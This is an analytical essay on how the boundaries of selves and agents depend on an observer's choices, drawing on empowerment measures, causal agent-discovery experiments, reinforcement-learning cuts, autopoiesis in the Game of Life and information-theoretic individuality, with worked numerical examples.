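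The biologist Michael Levin measures a self by the scale of its goals. On his account, a self reaches as far in space and time as the states it can detect and work towards. A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient has a tiny self, since it only compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a moment ago. A person can work for decades towards something that will happen after their death. Levin also thinks selves can merge and shrink. Cells that exchange signals can jointly build an organ, a goal that no single cell has, and he describes cancer as cells falling back to smaller goals.

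Levin draws a system's boundary around what it aims at, whereas empowerment depends on what it can bring about. Someone who works unsuccessfully for peace on another continent has a large self on Levin's measure, but that work adds nothing to their empowerment.

### A hand, a stick and a lamp

An example with invented numbers makes the threshold rule concrete. The blind man can give a yes-or-no command to three things. He can tell his hand to open or close, put the tip of his stick to the left or right of a crack, or switch a lamp on or off for a guest. (The lamp is a cheap one with a bad switch.) Each command sometimes leaves its target in the wrong state, with a probability p that is the same for both commands. The capacity in bits is then

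C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Target | Probability of failure | Capacity | Inside at threshold 0.9? | At 0.7? | At 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.01 | 0.92 bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Stick | 0.05 | 0.71 bits | no | yes | yes |
| Lamp | 0.10 | 0.53 bits | no | no | yes |

The man has three possible selves, depending on the threshold. Sutton and Barto's rule gives him a fourth, which contains none of these things, because the rule requires absolute control. For a two-way target that would take a full bit, and even his hand falls short because it fails once in a hundred tries.

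The table gives no basis for choosing one threshold over another. A threshold of 0.9 bits allows a failure rate of about 1.3%, 0.7 bits allows 5.3%, and 0.5 bits allows 11%. An observer who preferred round failure rates would have picked different thresholds.

A realist about selves could reply that the choice of threshold matters only when some things fall near it. In this example, any threshold between 0.72 and 0.91 gives the same self. If the man could command his limbs almost perfectly and everything else hardly at all, every reasonable observer would draw his boundary in the same place. That may be roughly true of an animal that uses no tools. But people control tools, vehicles and other people to intermediate degrees. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, makes this point with the example of a government, which controls its citizens but also influences a much wider circle through weaker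 and weaker links, with "only arbitrary or 'legislative' boundaries". Ismael thinks that the self is vague in the same way, and that people mostly fail to acknowledge it.

### More tries or a better aim

Suppose the man now has three tries instead of one, each press sets the lamp afresh, and someone tells him whether it is on.

| What the man may do | Probability that the lamp ends up wrong | Capacity |
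|---|---|---|
| Press once | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| Press three times without learning the result | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| Press up to three times, and stop when the lamp is right | 0.001 | 0.99 bits |

If he doesn't learn the result, only the last press matters. If he does, the lamp ends up wrong only when all three presses fail, which happens one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The lamp now passes the strictest threshold in the first table. Two presses would have been enough, because they lower the failure rate to 0.01, the same as the hand's on a single try.

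The 2005 definition of empowerment covers only agents that fix their whole sequence of actions in advance. Later work by Capdepuy, which Abel and colleagues build on, lets the agent respond to what it observes. Capdepuy also measures the actions' influence on every observation along the way, not just the last. If the man has to press three times, and all three resulting states of the lamp count, the total is 3 × 0.53, or 1.59 bits. So a modeller who has chosen "empowerment over three actions" still has to say whether the agent may react and which later states count.

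The ordinary idea of control also includes feedback. In his lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish control from causation. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but cannot correct its course after letting go, while a drone pilot can keep correcting the drone's course.

Repetition with feedback can produce control where a single action gives none. The result of one coin toss doesn't depend on which side the man wants, so the capacity from his wish to the result is zero. If he can toss the coin up to seven times and stop when it shows the side he wants, he fails with probability 1/128. His capacity is then 0.93 bits, slightly more than he has over his hand. With a long enough horizon, the self therefore includes anything he can keep randomizing until it reaches the state he wants and then leave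 alone.

This kind of growth is easy to confuse with learning. Suppose a month of practice lowers the stick's failure rate from 0.05 to 0.01.

| | One try | Two tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.71 bits | 0.97 bits |
| After practice | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bits (rounded) |

The man changes from row to row of the table, and the observer's horizon changes from column to column. An observer who gave the man one try in the first week and two tries a month later would report that his self had grown from 0.71 bits to 1.00, but could not tell how much of the growth came from practice. Always allowing two tries avoids that mistake but nearly hides the learning, because with two tries his capacity was already close to its ceiling in the first week.

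The modeller must choose the unit of the horizon too. If practice also makes the man faster, so that he can fit two tries into a second instead of one, his self grows when measured over a horizon of one second. An observer who measures the horizon in actions will miss this growth, even though the man himself has changed.

### Who is doing the controlling?

All these figures start from the man's command, but we have not yet explained what issues it. *On Being Someone* states the difficulty clearly. Walking across a room is something a person does, but regulating blood flow is only something their body does. A wink differs from a blink in the same way. The obvious explanation is that the person controls one and not the other, but this leaves open what the "I" that does the choosing is, and where it is.

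Defining the self's boundary as whatever the self controls is circular, because one must already know what the self is to find what it controls. The modeller can avoid this circularity by starting from something smaller, such as the motor nerves, and asking what that controls. But the boundary then depends on the modeller's choice of starting point.

Dennett faces this problem with the beaver. A critic might object that the beaver controls the shape of its dam less directly than the posture of its limbs. Dennett replies that it also controls its limbs less directly than the firing of its motor nerves, and asks whether the boundary should therefore go inside the limbs. "Surely not," he says. This is a good reply to the critic, but Dennett does not say how direct the control must be. The Markov blanket has the same regress of nearest causes, which here occurs on the output side.

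The boundary also depends on how the modeller measures outwards from the starting point. For example, a chain might have ten links, each of which copies the state of the one before it and fails one time in a hundred. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, an observer could measure in two ways.

- He measures everything from the original command. The first link has a capacity of 0.92 bits and gets in. By the second link, errors have accumulated and the capacity is only 0.86, so the self stops there. At the tenth link it is down to 0.56.
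- He adds the first link to the self, asks what the enlarged self controls, adds that, and so on. Each link controls the next with 0.92 bits, so the whole chain gets in.

Both are fair readings of "the self is what it controls". The step-by-step reading is closer to how people talk when they say the hand moves the stick and the stick moves the stone.

Artificial agents have the same problem, although engineers can inspect every part of them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues describe an example by Nan Jiang, a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could be the whole network together with the random-number generator that the program uses to vary its actions, or only the network's last few layers, with the earlier ones treated as part of its environment. Jiang proved that important quantities, including which policy is optimal, can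 change with this choice. (Whether a causal model contains an agent at all can depend on the choice of variables too.)

Some theories stipulate where the agent ends. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives a general description of behaviour from assumptions about physics. Before the derivation, it divides the world into external states and the agent's states, and divides the agent's states into those that the agent "has agency over" and those that it merely observes. In the paper's illustration, a person's muscles and nervous system are of the first kind, and the eyes and skin are of the second. The derivation cannot be evidence that the agent ends at the skin, because the skin was counted among the agent's states from the start.

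Ismael suggests a less arbitrary starting point. She argues against Dennett's comparison of the mind to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds although no termite is in charge. If a mind were like that, there would be no central actor from which to measure control. She compares the mind instead to a ship that steers by a map. Instruments feed a central map that marks the ship's position, an officer or a computer compares that position with the destination, and the crew carries out the resulting order. No single crew member needs to know where the ship is. Because the map combines information from every instrument and guides what the ship does next, she calls it the locus of both information and control.

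An experimenter can test whether a ship steers by its map without first drawing a boundary around the ship. He moves the marker two miles east on the map, and if the ship steers by the map, it will turn. He can't run this test on a termite colony, which has no map to alter. On the view that Ismael attributes to Dennett, the mind's running story about itself doesn't guide behaviour, so altering the story would change what a person says about their reasons but not how they act.

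This makes the choice of actor much less arbitrary for systems that have such a map, but it does not settle where the actor's boundary lies. Ismael warns against identifying the self with the machinery that produces its story, which would be like identifying "we, the people" with the voting machines. The experimenter still has to ask what the map controls and how reliably.

### What the modeller holds fixed

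Every failure rate holds only under certain conditions. Suppose the power is out one evening in five, and the lamp then stays dark whatever the man does. An observer who counts only evenings with power gets a capacity of 0.53 bits for a single press. Over all evenings the capacity is 0.34 bits, which is too low for even the loosest self in the table to include the lamp. The hand's failure rate of 0.01 likewise holds only if the man is awake and has not been lying on his arm.

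The amount of control is therefore never a property of the agent alone. Abel and colleagues prove that in some environments every agent has zero empowerment, because an environment may not respond to anything the agent does. They also describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes by chance. The lever has more effect in each room to the right, and in the last room it determines the light. If the light is part of the mouse's self whenever the mouse controls it, then that self grows as the mouse walks to the right, although the mouse has not changed.

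The modeller also decides which actions are available. The lamp's 0.99 bits depended on the option of leaving the lamp alone once it was right. If the man had to press at each of the three moments, learning the result would not help him, because the outcome would again depend only on the last press. Limits on memory or computing power reduce empowerment in the same way as missing actions.

Capdepuy pointed out that empowerment is also a potential quantity, because it depends on what the agent could do. A man who always turns the lamp on has a capacity of 0.53 bits over it, but his commands never vary, so they carry no information and his actual influence is measured as zero. Defining the self by potential control therefore includes many things the agent never touches, while defining it by actual control would remove the lamp from the man's self once his use of it became habitual.

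Finally, how finely the modeller divides the target can shift the result in either direction. For example, the lamp could have a dimmer with eight levels instead of a switch, and a tenth of his commands could land on a level next to the one he chose.

- An observer who records all eight levels sees the man miss one time in ten. On Sutton and Barto's rule, the dimmer is outside.
- An observer who records only "dim half" or "bright half" never sees a miss, provided that the man uses the lowest and highest levels. On the same rule, the dimmer is inside.
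- An observer who records all eight levels but uses the threshold of 0.9 bits puts the dimmer inside as well. It carries more than 2.4 bits, because eight options convey more than two even when some commands go astray.

That last result is a peculiarity of measuring in bits. The dimmer is ten times less reliable than the hand, yet it scores more than twice as high because it can be in more states. Dividing each score by its maximum, three bits for the dimmer and one for the hand, would make the hand score higher again. Dennett similarly explains autonomy with the engineer's notion of degrees of freedom, which for a robot arm depends on its joints and how each can vary. Counting options may suit someone who cares about autonomy, but reliability probably matters more for deciding whether the stick is part of the man.

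### The thermostat and the room

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and that temperature controls when the thermostat switches the heating on or off. If the self is whatever it controls, the room and the thermostat are each part of the other's self.

Suppose the room starts out cold or warm with equal probability. The thermostat turns the heater on if the room is cold and off if it is warm, but does the opposite 5% of the time. An hour later the room is warm if the heater was on and cold if it was off, except that the reverse happens 10% of the time. The room's influence on the heater setting is 0.71 bits. The heater's influence on the later temperature, given the earlier temperature, is only 0.12 bits. These add up to 0.83 bits, the total mutual information between the heater setting and the two temperatures.

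They add up exactly because of a conservation law that James Massey and Peter Massey proved in 2005, which Abel and colleagues extend to any two stretches of time. Abel and colleagues call the influence of observations on an agent's actions its plasticity. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the environment's plasticity equals the agent's empowerment. This is because they define both sides as taking in a history of signals and putting out a new one, so swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment. In their example of two poker players, Alice and Bob, each is the other's environment, so Alice's influence over Bob also measures how far Bob responds to her.

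They also prove that an agent cannot have the most plasticity and the most empowerment over the same period, because both are limited by the number of signals that the agent and its environment exchange. A thermostat that never made a mistake would be an extreme case. The room's influence on it would be a full bit, but on this measure its own influence on the room would be zero, because anyone who knew the earlier temperature would already know the heater setting.

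Most people would reject that conclusion, and an experiment supports them. If someone sets the heater by tossing a coin, its influence on the later temperature rises to 0.53 bits. The zero measures what the thermostat's actual behaviour adds to the room's own past in predicting the later temperature, while the 0.53 comes from making the thermostat behave in ways it never would by itself. Both figures are correct, but an observer who calls the thermostat a controller has decided that this other behaviour counts.

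Mutual influence is also a problem for Abel and colleagues' speculative proposal that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By their equality, an environment has both whenever the agent acting on it does, so if the slightly unreliable thermostat qualifies as an agent, the room does too.

Dennett's "care" and Levin's goals could separate the thermostat from the room. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat runs the heater until the temperature recovers. If someone instead jams the heater off, the room gets cold and does nothing to turn the heater back on. So only the thermostat counteracts disturbances to the other. However, goals are too easy to attribute if the only test is whether a description fits. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, could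 be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The window test is better because the broken thermostat can fail it, though the observer still chooses what to disturb and how long to wait.

### Checking the numbers

Once an observer has chosen the actor, target, horizon, permitted actions, background, grain and threshold, an experiment can test whether the lamp is inside the man's self. Someone with a different idea of selves could run the same experiment, get the same answer, and work out where the boundary would lie at any other threshold.

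The test for control has to be an intervention, since a man who waves every evening just as the street lights come on does not control them. A coin flip should determine each command to the lamp, and the observer should count how often the lamp does not follow the command.

In 1,000 presses, a lamp with a true failure rate of 0.10 will fail about 100 times, give or take ten. The measured capacity will usually lie between 0.50 and 0.56 bits, but in about one experiment in eight it will fall just below a threshold of 0.5 bits. With 10,000 presses, that would happen in fewer than one experiment in a thousand.

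## Can one choice of variables show an agent where another shows none?

The lamp experiment assumes that the man is an agent. A clockwork switch that sent the same random commands would get the same score. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment that could tell the two apart. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

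### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the experiment with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

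0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30.

Each variable also has a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, the one for the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. Pushing the mouse to the left once sets a variable without changing any mechanism. Moving the cheese to the left for hundreds of trials changes a mechanism, and the mouse has time to learn about the change.

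The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether any other responds. If he puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the mouse does better by going left, and it learns to do so. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the wrong side. Its policy therefore responds to both mechanisms, and two more tests show why:

- The experimenter makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse lands. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.
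- The experimenter makes the landing place independent of the mouse's choice. The mouse stops adapting to anything, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice brings about.

The response to the cheese's location passes both tests, because nothing in the model is downstream of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call such a link terminal. Their algorithm labels the variable that responds a decision and the variable it responds to a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. All other variables are labelled chance. Here the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is chance. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent.

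Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available option and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will. An experiment that tests too narrow a range of conditions can miss an agent. If the experimenter varies the chance of cheese on the right only between 0.6 and 0.9, going right succeeds with a probability between 0.55 and 0.70, so the mouse always goes right and looks no more adaptable than the rock. A wider range of trials would correct this error.

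### Leaving variables out

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes, even when the experiment is thorough. Kenton and colleagues state that if the modeller leaves out a utility but keeps its direct causes, the algorithm labels those causes as utilities, and if the modeller leaves out a decision but keeps its direct effects, it labels those effects as decisions.

Their example is a thermometer. A designer's blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes, and that determines whether its readings are correct.

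| Variables in the model | Decision | Chance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | none | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | none | Thermometer |

Suppose people begin to measure temperature on another scale. The modeller who includes all three variables sees the designer draw a different blueprint. The modeller who leaves out the blueprint sees only that the factory now makes a different thermometer, so he calls the thermometer the decision. The two don't contradict each other, because they mean different things by the thermometer's mechanism. The first means the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, and the second means how often each kind of thermometer occurs.

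All three modellers find an agent, so this example shows only that labels can move. The mouse example shows how an agent could disappear. In the last row below, the modeller records the colour of the walls, which makes no difference to the mouse.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position |
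| Choice, colour of the walls | none | none |

The third modeller would conclude that the mouse likes the right-hand square. The fourth finds no agent, but he has no evidence that the mouse isn't one. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a decision only if the model includes a utility that the decision serves, or a variable between the two, and his model includes neither. A conflict would need two models that both include the variables needed to find a decision and still disagree.

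### How long to wait

The thermostat looks like such a conflict. In the previous section it passed a test of goal-directedness by making up for an open window. Kenton and colleagues apply a stricter test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this test it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, are an agent. Likewise, when a program learns from reward and then stops learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not.

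A reader of the LessWrong post *Discovering Agents* objected that most people take agents to be physical systems, and that a thermostat plus its creation process counts as a physical object only on some views of what objects are. This is a fair complaint about the word "agent", but the test still gives one definite answer for the thermostat and another for the thermostat with its designers. Two observers who get different answers have tested different systems, just as they would get different weights if one weighed the blind man with his stick and the other without it.

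### How many agents?

The level of detail in a model can also change the number of agents. In a common design for learning programs, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action would bring, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's goal is a high prediction, while the critic's is an accurate one. When Kenton and colleagues include all the variables, their algorithm finds two agents with different utilities. They also model the same system with fewer variables, as one agent that tries to influence its surroundings and its reward. They consider both models accurate.

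They reject a third model, which treats the critic as an agent but not the actor. The usual analysis of that diagram implies that the program isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, which is false in any practical sense. So there can be more than one correct count of the agents in a system, but some counts can still be wrong.

The algorithm also makes mistakes of its own. When a human and a robot share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, because it distinguishes agents by their utilities rather than their bodies. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a failure and hope to fix it.

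### Moving the cut through one program

The modellers discussed so far changed which variables they included. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, keeps the program, its task and its data the same and moves only the boundary between agent and environment.

In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The central quantity, Q*, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts optimally afterwards. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before they process it. One can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program behaves the same either way. But the state is the full image in the first case and the shrunken image in the second, so Q* is generally different.

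Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program cannot tell A from B and predicts 0.5 for both. If the boundary places this limitation inside the agent, the environment has two states with fixed rewards, but if it places the limitation in the environment, there is only one state, and its reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

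| | Blindness in the agent | Blindness in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Bellman error (mean square) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Bellman error measures how far a prediction is from the average reward that follows plus the predicted value of the next state. Here there is no next state, so the error is the gap between the prediction and the average reward, which is 0.5 in both A and B. If the program has fitted its data as well as it can, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least the best possible average minus twice the square root of the squared error, which is 0.25 here. When the blindness is placed in the agent, this gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is true but useless because no reward in the example is below 0.

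The optimal policy can change as well. Suppose a game ends in a coin toss that the player wins on heads, and good play makes heads more likely. Jiang replaces the toss with two rooms, each with its own winning button, and the player enters the first room as often as the toss would have come up heads. A player who can't tell the rooms apart is no better off than before. A player who can tell them apart will always press the right button, so he has no reason to play well beforehand. Jiang infers that demonstrations by the second player can be useless to the first.

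His list of quantities that depend on the cut includes the value functions, the optimal policy, the reward that policy earns and the Bellman error. It does not include the program's behavior or the average reward that a fixed policy earns from the start of the task. The listed quantities are either predictions from a particular state or comparisons with an ideal player who can see that state. At the most extreme cut, the state includes every random number the game will ever use, so the ideal player knows them all in advance.

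Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 in this connection, but it is about what can be learned from data. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and there are so many states that none comes up twice. Rewards set by coin flips then look exactly like rewards that depend on the state in some unknown way. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably do better than guessing which kind it has been given, so none can tell whether a prediction of 0.5 everywhere is correct.

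An experimenter who could return to the same state would soon find out by checking whether the reward is the same each time. But what counts as the same state depends on the cut. Copying the computer's whole memory also restores its random-number generator, so the outcome repeats, whereas replaying the same screens and button presses may lead to a different outcome.

Jiang's solution is to prove guarantees that refer only to averages over the data the program naturally generates. These are the same for every cut, and in the example the guarantee is 0.5. He also wants to keep the other kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

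### Does there have to be a clean cut?

Jiang thinks any boundary is acceptable as long as one says where it is. Anna Harutyunyan reaches a similar view in *What Is an Agent?* (2020). According to Abel and colleagues, her paper also uses the example of a person with a stick.

In later work, she doubts that there must be a clean boundary. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, trace the strict separation of agent and environment to the Markov assumption, which holds that the present state contains everything needed to predict an action's effects. If it doesn't, an agent may have to improve the information available to it. Their main example comes from a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in his notebook. They also cite skilled Tetris players, who rotate pieces on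 the screen even when they could do so in their heads. Such actions bring no direct reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute them to a drive towards "coherence", a good coupling between agent and environment, which they distinguish from the drive for reward.

Coherence could explain why Otto keeps a notebook, but it does not show whether the notebook is part of him, because a coupling is a relation between two things. It does suggest that some changes in the boundary come from the agent and not from whoever is describing it. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, similarly proposes that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

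### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues combine several of these results into an argument about agency. Their frame has four parts, one for each condition in a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a separate commitment by the describer, and so whether it is an agent depends on those commitments too.

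Jiang's results are good evidence for the first part of this, the boundary. But a new boundary picks out a new system, so it is unsurprising that the properties differ. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, but reply that their argument does not depend on the boundary alone.

On the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. They claim that in some cases one plausible choice of causal variables identifies an agent and another rules it out. They adapt this from Kenton and colleagues, but the thermometer example supports only a weaker claim, because every modeller finds an agent in it. Kenton and colleagues say only that coarse-graining "may have an impact" on whether agents are discovered. The mouse disappears from the model with the walls, but that model doesn't rule out an agent.

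Their case about goals is stronger. Besides the stuck thermostat, they mention a rock, which could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with having no preferences, because every action is optimal if all outcomes are worth zero. Someone who only watches the mouse go right a hundred times can't tell whether it wants the cheese, the right-hand square or nothing at all.

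However, this problem arises when the experimenter only watches, and Abel and colleagues say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". If he moves the cheese and the mouse follows it, he can rule out the right-hand square as its goal. He can also rule out indifference, if he assumes that an indifferent mouse would have no reason to change its habits. The describer still has to decide that adapting in this way makes a goal meaningful, but the rock then no longer counts as having a meaningful goal.

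Whether a system meets the last condition, adaptivity, depends on which changes count. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense that it changes the rule connecting the two. An observer who specifies what must change, and in response to what, gets a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues specify that the policy must change in response to a change in the effects of actions.

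Some verdicts are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues describe adaptivity as whether, and how much, a system's inputs influence its outputs. The broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees. Because its output never changes, no choice of which changes count can make it adaptive. If the boundary stays around the device, it fails their definition of an agent whatever goal anyone attributes to it. Applying the definition may still require a frame, but some conclusions are ruled out whichever frame an observer chooses.

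### What a proof would need

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to later work. The experiment of Kenton and colleagues already provides enough for a rough version. Let a frame F consist of a set of variables, a range of permitted changes to their mechanisms, and a time to wait for a response. Let A(F) be 1 if the algorithm finds an agent and 0 if it doesn't. Agency depends on the frame if there are two frames for which

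A(F) ≠ A(F′).

The mouse example proves this, because A is 1 for the choice, position and cheese, and 0 for the choice and wall colour. The proof is easy because the definition allows any frame, however unsuitable. A more interesting theorem would have to specify which frames are admissible. Kenton and colleagues offer some rules for this, such as that it must be clear how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable may exclude a value of another.

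Proving that the choice is arbitrary would be even harder, because the thermometer example suggests a reason to prefer some admissible frames to others. Someone with the full model can predict what the other two modellers will find, but neither of them can derive the full model from their own.

That reason favours larger models and sets no limit on their size. Suppose the designer wants correct readings only because they sell thermometers. If a fourth modeller adds sales, correctness becomes a chance variable and sales become the utility. A fifth might add what the designer does with the money. Each new variable can change what the model treats as the designer's ultimate goal, but the blueprint remains a decision in all these models.

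## Can a system fix its own boundary without an observer?

Everyone who modelled the thermometer had to choose variables before testing. Some biologists think living things are different because they make their own boundaries. A cell builds the membrane that encloses it whether or not anyone observes it, so an observer might only have to find out what the cell is doing.

### Making one's own boundary

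The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-making "autopoiesis" in the 1970s. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* quotes an early definition that describes a cell as a network of chemical reactions that produces the molecules that carry out those reactions. The cell can replace all its matter and still be the same cell, as long as the network keeps running.

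Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, divides autopoiesis into two conditions. A system must produce the components that keep it going, and it must build and maintain its own boundary. Beer studies both in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape and returns to its original form every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

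Beer counts a glider as 22 cells, the five live ones and the seventeen empty ones that touch them. The rule counts live neighbours, so one extra live cell among the seventeen can destroy the glider. When nothing else is nearby, the glider's own live cells determine which of the seventeen stay empty. The glider therefore maintains its own boundary, a layer of empty cells that someone who listed only the live cells would miss.

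Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, worked out what sustains a glider. They treat each application of the rule to a three-by-three patch as a process that switches the centre cell or leaves it alone. The result of one process helps trigger others at the next step. These links form a network of 352 processes and 5,912 dependencies. Thirty-two of the processes trigger nothing further in the network, so Beer and colleagues treat the results of those processes as waste that the glider sheds.

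They used the network to work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They considered every arrangement of a 78-cell patch containing the glider and two layers around it. Of the arrangements with a glider at the centre, only about 1 in 786 still have one after the next step. In most computer models of biological cells, a researcher decides when the cell is dead, for example when some chemical falls below a set level. Here the limit on survival follows from the glider's own organisation and the rules of the grid.

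An observer still has to decide what counts as the same glider. If a stray live cell disrupts the network for one step and the glider then re-forms, Beer and colleagues count the first glider as dead. They concede that the opposite choice would change the limits of survival, and so call their result "still partially observer dependent". *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) lists two looser rules. A pattern could keep its identity as long as it can become closed again, or as long as any closed network persists, even a different one.

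The two conditions are also easy to meet. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that they hold for a block, a square of four live cells that never changes. The paper conjectures that they hold for every pattern that stays put, repeats or travels. Outside the Game of Life, *A Tale of Two Principles* reports the objection that Varela's closure does not clearly separate living things from a candle flame or the water cycle.

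Closure does not always give one answer either. As *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) explains, the various accounts of closure all take the form of a fixed-point condition. If F(S) is everything that the members of a set S produce, S is closed when

F(S) = S.

Suppose that molecules A and B make each other, and that C and D make each other. Then {A, B}, {C, D} and all four together are fixed points. The observer can exclude the set of four by requiring a connected network. But if C slightly speeds up the production of A, the observer has to decide whether that link is strong enough to connect the two pairs.

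Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil developed a stricter version, which *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* summarises. A constraint modifies a process without itself changing on the timescale of that process, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out intact. A set of constraints is closed when each depends on another in the set for its existence and helps to produce another. On this account, the blind man's stick is outside him because his body does not produce it. Dennett's beaver dam is arguably still inside, since the beaver both depends on it and rebuilds it.

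Whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* gives the example of an amoeba's outer membrane, which constrains what enters and leaves, but is also a process because the amoeba constantly repairs it. The relevant timescale is that of the process being constrained, which limits the observer's freedom to choose one. For example, an enzyme that lasts for days really is stable during a reaction that takes a millisecond.

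Beer's method is harder to extend to real chemistry. Beer and colleagues say it is not yet clear what a network of processes would be in a continuous medium, which has no separate cells to connect. So nobody can yet apply their method to Pearson's chemical spots.

### Predicting one's own future

A visitor to another planet might not know what its living things are made of. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, want a procedure that would find them anyway. They propose that an individual is something that carries information from its own past into its future. Let S be the proposed system, E everything else on the list, and n the time step. Two of their measures are

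autonomy: A* = I(S at n+1 ; S at n)

non-closure: nC = I(S at n+1 ; E at n | S at n).

Autonomy is how much the system's present state helps an observer predict its next one. Non-closure is how much knowing the environment as well improves that prediction. When non-closure is zero, the system is informationally closed, a notion that Nils Bertschinger and others had developed earlier. The environment may still affect a closed system, as long as the effects are predictable from the system's own state.

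Krakauer and colleagues look for an individual by starting with a few variables and adding more. They see grounds for a larger boundary when autonomy rises and non-closure falls. Suppose two cells, a and b, each hold 0 or 1 and swap values at every step. The table shows the measures for cell a alone and for the pair in three situations.

| Situation | a alone: autonomy | a alone: non-closure | Pair: autonomy | Pair: non-closure |
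|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, all four states equally common | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Two steps, all four states equally common | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One step, a and b always match | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the first row, the procedure works well. Cell a's current value does not predict its next one, which comes from b, so the boundary should grow to include both. In the second row, the observer looks only at every other step, when each value is back where it started, so a predicts itself perfectly and is closed without b. In the third row, the cells start with the same value. The swap still takes place, but it doesn't show in the data, so a looks like an individual again.

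Krakauer and colleagues recognise the first of these difficulties, calling the choice of time scale critical, and they do not supply the variables. They expect the procedure itself to provide support for some variables and time scales over others. But the formulas do not determine whether one step or two is the right interval for the cells. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) raises the second difficulty, that the measures depend on how often each state occurred in the data. It instead uses measures of the underlying mechanism, obtained by setting a system to each of its states.

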